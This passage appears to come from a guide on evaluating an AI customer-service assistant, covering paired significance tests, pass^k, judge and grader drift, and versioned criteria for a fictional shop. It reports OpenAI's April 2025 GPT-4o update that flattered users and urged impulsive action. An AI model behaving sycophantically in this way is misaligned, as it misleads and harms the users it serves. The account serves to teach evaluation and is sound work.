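| Old version passes | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The result changed on 26 of the 200 requests, improving on 20 and worsening on 6. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these changes fixes and breaks. The other 174 requests can't show which version is better, because both versions passed or both failed.

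McNemar's exact test calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the new prompt made no difference. Each changed result would then be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. In 26 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, happens about 0.9% of the time (p ≈ 0.009), so the new prompt is probably better.

Someone who treated the paired results as two independent samples would get an improvement of 7 ± 7.2 points. That range just includes zero, so they might conclude that the test had shown nothing. But their calculation allows for one version happening to get easier requests, which can't happen when both versions get the same ones. Taking the pairing into account gives 7 ± 4.9 points.

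An unpaired test would need about 2.2 times as many requests per version to be as precise. This is close to the median ratio of 2.15 that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found across 40 pairs of models.

The test assumes that the 200 requests are independent, an assumption a team can easily violate. Rao and Callison-Burch found that adding five graded examples to a judge's instructions raised its accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts and making 32 correct ones wrong. McNemar's test would have given a p-value of about 0.02, but they chose not to use it because several of the verdicts concerned the same student's answer and were likely to be right or wrong together. The shop avoids this problem by counting each request once, however many checks its reply has to pass.

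Trying many prompts also weakens the result, since the best of ten will often look good by luck. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI responses, corrects for this with the Holm procedure, which sets a stricter standard the more comparisons there are. At the usual 5% threshold, the shop's result would still be statistically significant if it were the best of five comparisons, but not if it were the best of six.

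A small p doesn't make the six worse replies acceptable. If one of them had contained an invented promise, the new version would have failed, however many other replies had improved. Someone should read all 26 changed results, because some of the changes may be grading errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several such problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

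If an automated judge grades the comparison, some of the changes in grades will come from the judge rather than the replies. The team can estimate how many are random by having the judge grade the old replies twice. Random changes tend to add both fixes and breaks, which makes a real improvement harder to see. A judge biased toward the new style can also give the new replies higher grades when they are no better.

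### Succeeding once or every time

Each version answered each request only once in this comparison. Since the assistant's replies vary, a request that passed today might fail tomorrow. Anthropic describes two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent:

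pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. It has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Because these measures give such different results for the same agent, the team has to choose the one that matches how people use the product.

Pass@3 would suit the shop if the assistant showed an employee three drafts and the employee reliably picked a good one. When the assistant automatically sends a single reply, the customer can't choose among drafts. Anthropic recommends pass^k for products like this, where users expect consistent behaviour. A trade customer who sends three similar requests in a month will notice if the third gets a worse answer.

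The team can't work out pass^3 by cubing the overall pass rate, because some requests are harder than others. If the new version had an 87% chance of passing on every request, pass^3 would be 66%. If it always passed 87% of the requests and always failed the rest, pass^3 would be 87%. These cases call for different work, because in the first the assistant is unreliable on every request, while in the second it fails on the same requests every time, so the team can find and fix those failures.

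To tell them apart, the shop has to run each of the 200 requests several times, starting afresh each time so that one attempt can't affect the next. Three runs produce 600 replies but still cover only 200 independent requests, so the team shouldn't calculate its margin of error as if there were 600.

### Deciding when some verdicts remain open

The 87% also depends on how to judge replies to customers in hardship, which the managers haven't settled. Six of the 200 requests come from these customers, and people could reasonably pass or fail the replies from both versions. The figures so far count all these replies as passes. The team recalculates the results, counting them all as fails.

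| Conclusion | If all six fail | If all six pass | Does it hold at both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is better than the old one | 84% against 77% | 87% against 80% | Yes |
| The new version reaches the 85% bar | 84% | 87% | No |

The comparison between the versions holds because the six requests change both scores by the same amount, leaving 20 fixes and 6 breaks. If the old version were already in use, the shop could replace it with the new one without settling the hardship question. But this is the assistant's first release, so it has to meet the bar, and whether it does depends on verdicts that nobody has agreed on. The shop's rule is to release only if the conclusion holds at both ends of the range.

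A ruling on whether replies should mention a possible exception would allow each of the six replies to be marked as a pass or a fail. Counting them as half passes would raise the score to 85.5%, which clears the bar, but it would leave the managers' disagreement unresolved.

The shop can also release the assistant for fewer customers. According to its page on users, an employee already checks hardship cases first. If the assistant doesn't handle those requests, 168 of the remaining 194 replies (87%) pass, and no verdicts are open. The limit of about 1.5% on invented promises still applies, so for now the shop releases this version only to draft replies that an employee approves before they are sent.

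## Checking the criteria against what happens to users

The team had marked one requirement "not yet known": that the customer does not have to write again about the same request. It can start measuring this once the shop's assistant is drafting replies for employees to approve and send.

A reply can meet every criterion and still not solve the customer's problem. Suppose the assistant correctly refuses the kettle refund, explains that the 30-day return period has ended, and tells the customer to contact the manufacturer if the kettle develops a fault. The graders pass it. But a neighbour took in the parcel and kept it for two weeks, so the customer thinks she has had the kettle for 27 days. Because the reply doesn't mention the delivery date, she assumes the shop has made a mistake and writes again. None of the graders noticed that the date was missing, because they all had the order record.

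Teams can check their criteria by asking customers what they think or watching what they do, but this evidence can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on such evidence when it decided to release a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

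The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In one of them, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training uses reward signals to make some kinds of response more likely than others. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

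Before the launch, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

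OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also helped train the update. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the A/B test was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI wasn't testing for it.

The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update, and it launched. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions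 with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user who is told that quitting her job is a brilliant idea may give a thumbs-up months before she finds out whether quitting was a good decision.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try updates early. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

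Neither account reports the test scores or how often expert testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. The episode therefore can't show that a vague objection should always stop a release. But it is a good reason to ask testers which conversations felt wrong and to turn those into a test before launching.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about how much a product helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR (2026). The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

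Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, estimates the slowdown at 19% or 24% from the same data, depending on how the average effect is defined. The data also can't show whether AI helped on 3% of the tasks, 82%, or somewhere in between.

METR's later results look quite different:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
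| Trial from August 2025, returning developers | 10 developers | 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more) |
| Trial from August 2025, new developers | 47 developers | 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median self-reported speed gain of 3 times |
| Pilot, November 2026 | People using one of two Claude models | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

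Both estimates from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task of making a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This measures the improvement between the two models, not the benefit of having AI at all.

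The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, so it is no guide to current ones. The gap between felt and measured benefit may have lasted longer. In METR's survey (2026), its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

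People make similar misjudgements on everyday tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. One group predicted that a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When other people did the tasks, it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people using the chatbot took ten seconds longer, partly because they had to write or paste in a prompt.

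Using AI didn't correct the mistake. The researchers assigned some people to use AI on two tasks, and those people then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while people who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. The people who had started with AI were also more likely to think it saved time. Some may have wanted less effort, since people in the second study found the tasks slightly easier with AI. Still, a team that treats frequent use as proof of a benefit could be measuring habit instead.

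The shop wants to know whether the assistant saves its employees time, but minutes per reply will fall if the drafts are good and also if employees stop checking them. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written financial briefs that each contained nine figures. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The shop should therefore report the minutes saved alongside the number of wrong replies that employees approved.

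The check should also measure the whole job rather than one stage of it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, reviewing became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A shop that counts drafts per hour could miss a similar backlog of drafts waiting for employees to approve them.

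### What "resolved" can hide

Companies that sell customer service software often report how many conversations their AI resolved. Some also charge per resolution, so they have to define what counts as one. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, for example, costs $0.99 per resolution after a monthly allowance.

Fin counts two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that the answer helped, for instance by writing "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer receives an answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Fin's charge as applying only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which leaves out assumed resolutions.

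Suppose the kettle customer asks such an agent whether the guarantee covers a lid that won't close, and it explains the 30-day returns policy instead. She gives up and closes the window. A day later, the conversation is counted as an assumed resolution. According to Fin's FAQ, the business pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

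The definition excludes some failures. Fin doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, or if she never answers a clarifying question. It also deducts the charge if she later returns to the same conversation for more help. But nothing in the definition reverses the resolution if she phones the shop or complains to her bank.

Silence is hard to classify fairly because many satisfied customers also leave without confirming that the answer helped. Imagine 1,000 conversations in which 250 customers confirm that the answer helped, 450 go silent after it and 300 ask for a person. Counting silence as resolution gives a reported rate of 70%. If a third of the silent customers gave up, only 55% of the conversations were resolved, and the business paid $148.50 for the 150 wrongly counted as resolved. A business can estimate the true rate more accurately by reporting confirmed and assumed resolutions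 separately, then asking a random sample of the silent customers whether they got what they needed.

### Testing a criterion against an outcome

The shop can now check whether its criteria predict outcomes that matter to customers. For each main criterion, it chooses a later outcome and compares the results for replies that passed with the results for those that failed. It runs a controlled comparison where it can, and reads the cases where a reply passed but the outcome was bad, or failed but the outcome was good.

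No outcome is a perfect measure, so the team should write down how each one could mislead.

| Criterion | Outcome | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reply tells a refused customer what they can still do | The customer contacts the shop again about the same request within seven days | Customers who give up don't write |
| The decision follows the returns policy | A supervisor reverses the decision within a month | Supervisors mostly see cases where the customer objected |
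| Statements about legal rights are accurate | The customer wins a formal complaint | Most customers never check their rights |
| The tone suits the customer's situation | The customer orders again within six months | Price and need probably matter more than one letter |

For the first criterion, the team counts contact by email, phone or chat, and matches it to the order number. A person who doesn't know whether the reply passed decides whether each message concerns the same request. Thank-you notes and photos the shop asked for don't count. The team also grades the reply the employee sent, which may differ from the assistant's draft.

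In the first month, the shop sends 1,000 refusals, and every decision is correct. The invented results separate simple requests, where the customer has changed their mind, from complicated ones, which involve a possible fault or hardship.

| Type of request | Wrote again after a reply that passed | Wrote again after a reply that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 56 of 700 (8%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Complicated | 52 of 200 (26%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
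| All | 108 of 900 (12%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

In the bottom row, repeat contact is twice as common after replies that failed the criterion. But most of those replies went to customers with complicated requests, who often write again whatever the reply contains. The difference is only two points for simple requests and about seven for complicated ones. With so few failing replies, either difference could be due to chance.

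A controlled comparison removes this problem because the shop randomly assigns customers with simple requests to two groups. Refusals to one group explain the guarantee and say whom to contact, while refusals to the other omit this but keep the usual link to the guarantee terms at the bottom. Customers who write again stay in the same group. The trial deliberately breaks the shop's rule that 85% of replies must pass, so the managers have to approve it first.

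The shop needs about 1,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 11%. Reaching that number takes four months at 740 simple refusals a month. Suppose 120 customers write again in the group that gets the explanation (8%) and 165 in the group that doesn't (11%). The difference is three points, give or take about two, so the explanation probably reduces repeat contact.

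The saving is small. Three percentage points of 740 refusals is about 22 messages a month, or less than two hours of an employee's time. Knowing about the guarantee will also help a customer whose kettle breaks next spring, but a seven-day measure can't detect that benefit. A team that looked only at this outcome might therefore drop the criterion. The managers can reasonably keep it because they think customers deserve the information, as long as they don't claim that the trial proved its full value.

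The individual cases can be more useful than the averages. In the first month, 108 customers wrote again after a reply that had passed. The team reads their messages and finds that 45 understood the refusal and wanted to argue, 38 disputed the delivery date, and 25 found the wording confusing. The first group doesn't point to a fault in the replies. The second group reveals an unwritten requirement that a refusal should state the delivery date it counts from.

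Another 76 customers didn't write again even though the reply they received failed the criterion. Some may have already known about the guarantee, and others may have given up, as Fin's silent customers might. The shop can't tell from its records which customers did which, so it emails a short question to all 76 and phones some of those who don't answer. If most of them knew what they could do, the criterion may be stricter than customers need. If most had given up, the seven-day measure is making bad replies look harmless.

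### Whether real use makes evaluations unnecessary

If outcomes are what matter, a team might skip the criteria and stored tests, and instead try the product itself, release it, monitor what happens and run A/B tests. *Evals Are NOT All You Need*, by Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam (O'Reilly), quotes this view as "Evals are dead; A/B testing is key".

Nobody can write tests for requests they haven't imagined. Reganti and Badam give the example of a customer who asks whether she can return an item after her dog chewed the box. Customers also change what they ask as they learn what a product can do. Steve (2026) adds in *Eval Theatre*, a blog post about product management, that test messages are cleaner than real ones and come from people who already know what failure looks like. He describes teams whose score rises from 0.71 to 0.74, though nobody knows what the numbers mean or what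 the team would have done if the score had fallen. This is an extreme form of the gap between results and fixes that van der Maden and colleagues found in their interviews.

Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI agents and so has an interest in promoting it, says it built its product because evaluations weren't enough. But it also says it needs evaluations to change that product without breaking it for customers. Notes from AI Engineer, which runs conferences, on a 2025 talk about monitoring take a similar position. They point out that running the same automated judges on live traffic isn't enough, because a judge designed around known failures can still miss new ones.

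Both sides can cite the GPT-4o update. The stored tests missed the sycophancy, and real use exposed it within two days. But the A/B test had missed it too, and the update had reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI was sure of the problem. A test aimed at sycophancy might have caught it before anyone outside the company saw it.

The value of online experiments also depends on how many users a product has. ChatGPT had 500 million a week at the time, so OpenAI could collect a lot of data in a day. The shop needs four months to detect a three-point difference and can't wait that long after every change to the prompt, but it can rerun 200 stored requests the same day. An online experiment can also detect a failure such as an invented refund promise only if some customers receive the promise.

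Trying the product yourself works best when you are its typical user. Steve notes that programmers who build coding agents use them constantly and can usually check whether the code works, whereas doctors don't test a clinical tool between patients. Similarly, the shop's developers rarely need a refund from it. Anthropic finds that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, but that this approach often stops working once a product is in use and people report that it feels worse after a change.

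Steve also reports an argument from Shankar, who led the EvalGen study, that teams often start A/B tests before they have read enough outputs. When they do read them, they find different errors from the ones they had assumed. An A/B test can show that customers write back less often with one prompt than with another, but someone still has to think of a prompt worth testing. The shop wouldn't have thought of adding the delivery date without reading those 38 messages.

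Reganti and Badam propose treating stored tests and live monitoring as parts of one process, in which failures found in real use become new tests. They accept that some companies rely mainly on live signals and that this may suit some products. It could suit a joke generator with millions of users better than an assistant that turns down refund requests.

Steve suggests two quick ways to find out whether a set of evaluations is worth keeping. The first is to bring back a fault the team has already fixed and see whether the score drops. The shop could delete the line about guarantees from a copy of its prompt and rerun the 200 requests. If the pass rate barely moves, the test isn't measuring what the team thinks it is. The second is to name the last decision that changed because of an evaluation. The shop can point to its decision to keep having employees approve every draft, which it made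 because the test couldn't rule out invented promises.

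## Updating the criteria without losing comparability

Six months after the release, the fictional shop's pass-all rate has fallen from 87% to 78%, and an engineer proposes going back to the old prompt. That would help only if the assistant has become worse. The requests may have become harder, because the shop now also sells second-hand appliances, whose guarantees vary. The graders may have become stricter without noticing. The criteria have certainly changed, because the team began requiring every refusal to state the delivery date after 38 customers wrote back to dispute it.

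### Dividing up the nine points

The team can separate these causes because it kept an anchor set, a fixed set of stored requests and outputs that it regrades whenever the criteria or the graders change. The shop's set contains the 194 requests that decided the release and the replies the assistant gave at the time. The graders first regrade those replies under the old criteria and again pass 87%, so they don't seem to have changed. The team then changes one thing at a time, with these invented results:

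| Version of the assistant | Requests | Criteria | Pass-all rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Old | Old | 87% | |
| Release | Old | New | 80% | −7 from stricter criteria |
| Current | Old | New | 82% | +2 from the system |
| Current | New | New | 78% | −4 from harder requests |

The seven-point drop from the stricter criteria is the most reliable of these figures. It comes from 13 stored replies that used to pass and now fail, and anyone can open them and see that the delivery date is missing. The two-point gain from the current version is much less certain. On the same 194 requests, that version fixed 14 replies and broke 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time. The four-point difference comes from comparing the old requests with 200 different ones, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. The team can tell the engineer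 that stricter criteria explain most of the fall, but it can't yet be sure that the requests are harder.

The assistant may also do worse on new requests because the team kept rerunning the old ones while editing the prompt and gradually fitted the prompt to them. To check, the team can run the release version on the new requests. If that version also scores about four points lower on them, the new requests are probably harder.

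The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the current version's replies to the old requests would score 85% under the old criteria. Changing the system first then gives 87%, 85%, 82% and 78%, so the system accounts for −2 points and the criteria for only −3. The system's effect changes sign because the current version is better than the old one by today's criteria but worse by the old criteria. This can happen because the new prompt includes an instruction to state the delivery date, so fewer of its replies break the new rule, while the replies have become slightly worse in other ways.

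One solution is to average over the possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this using Shapley values, a method from game theory, when it divides a change in a model's performance among several shifts in its data. For the two orders above, the averages are −5 for the criteria and 0 for the system. Averaging over all the orders of three causes would also require the release version's replies to the new requests, which the shop may no longer be able to produce. For example, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that the company had not provided a fixed copy of that later version.

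A small team would do better to choose one order and keep to it. Changing the criteria first has the advantage of needing only stored replies from the old version and comparing both versions by the shop's current standard.

The anchor set has to include everything a grader needs, such as the order record as it stood on the day of the request. Otherwise, a kettle that was 41 days old then will look more than 200 days old when someone regrades the reply.

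### Keeping the graders fixed

Suppose the shop had switched to a new version of its automated judge that raised every pass rate by three points. The old replies would have scored 83% under the new criteria instead of 80%, and the team would have thought that its new rule lowered the pass rate by four points rather than seven. Regrading the old replies under the old criteria would reveal the error, because the new judge would pass 90% of them, three points more than the old judge did.

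A new version of an AI judge can score the same work differently from the old one, and the change varies by model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three AI judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 had and strong ones higher, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments were still specific to each one. A team that checked only the average would have concluded that Mistral had become slightly more lenient.

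Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on stored examples before a new judge grades anything important. If the new judge doesn't separate good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently by more than random variation would explain, the team should rescore the old work or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can adjust them. For a pass/fail judge like the shop's, the team can instead count how many verdicts changed in each direction. If the new judge passes ten replies the old one failed and fails ten the old one passed, the pass rate stays the same even though the standard has changed.

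The test identifies the kind of change better than its size. On the stored examples, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, but on the larger pool the difference was 0.73.

Providers can also change a model without telling the teams that use it as a judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitors for this by regularly having the judge rescore stored examples that people have already labelled. The examples and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 examples, one rescored for every five new outputs, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each.

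Too few examples can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the smaller setup attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot responses, although only the judge had changed.

### How people's standards change

Keeping the same human graders doesn't guarantee a fixed standard either. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that people judged often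 in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Individual voters became less willing to accept either answer over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

The voters wrote their own prompts, which could have become harder. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language and several measures of difficulty, but they didn't have the text, so they could have missed something. They also can't tell whether voters wanted better answers or just noticed more flaws.

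They measure the drift on other unchanged models and subtract it, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The shop can do something similar by mixing old replies with new ones, removing the dates, and having people grade them all in the same session. If the graders have become harsher, both sets will score lower, and the difference between them should stay about the same.

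Changes in satisfaction also vary from person to person. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after eight weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot. On average, the employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected. Of the most enthusiastic group, 68% became less enthusiastic, while 40% of the sceptics became more positive. Some of this change is probably statistical, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Still, a survey in the first week would have given the department too favourable a picture.

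People may also tire of some qualities sooner than others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to AI systems, some designed to seek a relationship with the user. These systems were more appealing at first, but their appeal faded while their helpfulness ratings stayed steady. A team that surveys users only at launch could therefore give too much weight to initial appeal.

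### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

Users can also object to a new version because they relied on the old one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT for most users. Willison wrote the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), that the biggest complaint on Reddit was the loss of GPT-4o.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after major AI releases. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Opinion partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about the replacement died down. People who post about AI on Reddit aren't typical users, and the people posting after a release may differ from those posting before it.

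*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 #Keep4o posts on X from 381 accounts. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were almost twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). So some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change, and no evaluation of GPT-5's outputs could have predicted that anger.

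Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that he also admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much users valued some of GPT-4o's traits. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

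On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's popularity, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI gave more notice for later retirements. In May 2026, its *Model release notes* gave 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

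GPT-5 could be better by most of OpenAI's measures and still worse for someone who valued GPT-4o's manner. But users' affection for a model doesn't prove that it is good for them, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users. A backlash is a good reason to reconsider the criteria, but the team shouldn't simply adopt whatever the protesters preferred.

Before the shop changes models, it can show old and new replies side by side to the employees who approve drafts, and ask what they would miss about the old ones. It can then keep the old model available for a few weeks while they adjust.

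### What should stay fixed

A team can adapt to changing expectations without rewriting everything if it separates the lasting parts of a criterion from the rest. For the shop's refusals, the division might look like this:

| Part | Current requirement | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | The customer learns what the shop decided, why, and what they can do next | No |
| Limits | The reply follows the returns policy, promises no refund that the shop hasn't issued and says nothing false about legal rights | No |
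| Style | Plain and courteous, with no marketing | Yes, if customers' reactions change |
| Length | Short enough to read on a phone without scrolling | Yes |
| Level of detail | States the delivery date, and whom to contact if it mentions a guarantee | Yes, as the team learns what customers need |

The limits should refer to rules without copying their details. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, the limit "follows the returns policy" can stay the same, but the program that checks it needs the new number. Each stored request should include the policy that applied at the time, or refusals that were correct under the old policy will count as mistakes.

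Whether a quality is a setting or part of the purpose depends on the product. OpenAI could treat warmth as a setting because most people use ChatGPT to get something done. In a companionship app, warmth is much of the purpose, and changing it would make a different product. Likewise, if the shop wants its assistant to persuade customers to accept store credit instead of a refund, it should start a new series of scores, because the old scores measured how well the assistant did a different job.

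### A routine for maintaining the criteria

The shop gives each criterion a version number, a date and a reason, and records how the release replies score under it. One person is responsible for updating the record.

| Version | Date | Change to the criterion for refusals | Reason | Release replies that pass all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | First version used for a release | Error analysis before the release | 87% |
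| 2 | 20 April | The reply must state the delivery date | 38 customers disputed the date after replies that had passed | 80% |
| 3 | 6 July | A follow-up reply may leave out the date if an earlier one stated it | Customers complained about repetition | 80% |

Version 3 had no effect on the score because the anchor set contains only first messages. The team therefore collects follow-up messages in a second set and leaves the original 194 requests unchanged. It grades both sets for a while so that the old and new series of scores overlap.

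The team keeps a separate log of rulings on hard cases. For example, one customer counts her 30 days from when she collected the parcel from a neighbour, not from when the courier delivered it. The log records the argument for each date, the ruling, the reason for it, and who made the ruling. The next grader who sees such a case applies the same ruling. If similar cases keep coming up, the team adds the ruling to the criterion and regrades any stored replies it affects.

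The team also keeps reading fresh traces on the schedule it adopted when it first looked for criteria. *AI Evals* recommends analysing a new system's failures every week until the patterns settle, after which once a month may be enough. Some events call for an early review:

- a serious incident, a surge in complaints or an unexplained change in a score
- a new model, prompt or feature, or a major bug fix
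- a change to the returns policy, or a new kind of customer or product

*AI Evals* suggests running a check less often, or retiring it, once every output passes, starting with expensive checks such as automated judges. Anthropic instead moves tests that a system reliably passes into its regression suite. The shop can decide by weighing a check's cost against the harm it might prevent. It should keep the cheap program that looks for invented refund promises, even if the program hasn't found one all year, but it can retire a judge that looks for stiff greetings.

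Tests that every output passes can also hide improvements. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes a code review tool, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests didn't include the longer, more complex tasks on which the model had improved. So when the shop retires a check, it should look for a harder requirement to test.

*AI Evals* accepts that scores from different periods may stop being comparable as the tests change, and recommends tracking long-term progress with business measures such as revenue or the number of active users. But those measures also depend on prices, advertising and the season. An anchor set gives the shop a more direct comparison, but someone has to regrade 194 replies.

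### Lowering the bar to fit the assistant

The assistant scores 78%, below the 85% the shop requires for a release. Many of the failing replies mention a guarantee without saying whom to contact, and someone proposes dropping the requirement to name a contact because customers can look it up. Without that requirement, the pass-all rate on the new requests rises to 86%.

The looser rule explains most of the eight-point gain. When the team regrades the release replies under it, their score rises from 80% to 86%, although the replies are unchanged. The team hasn't improved the assistant and shouldn't report the new figure as progress.

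The looser rule could still be right, but the team needs a reason that comes from customers, as it does for any change to a criterion. The shop's trial doesn't provide one. It tested the contact details and the explanation of the guarantee together, so it can't show how much each helped. The proposal came up only because the assistant kept leaving out the contact details.

Graders who get used to the assistant's faults can also relax a standard without changing its wording. The team can test for this by adding 20 unmarked replies that failed in March to each new batch. If graders now pass six of them under the same criterion, the team should find out why before trusting the other grades in the batch.

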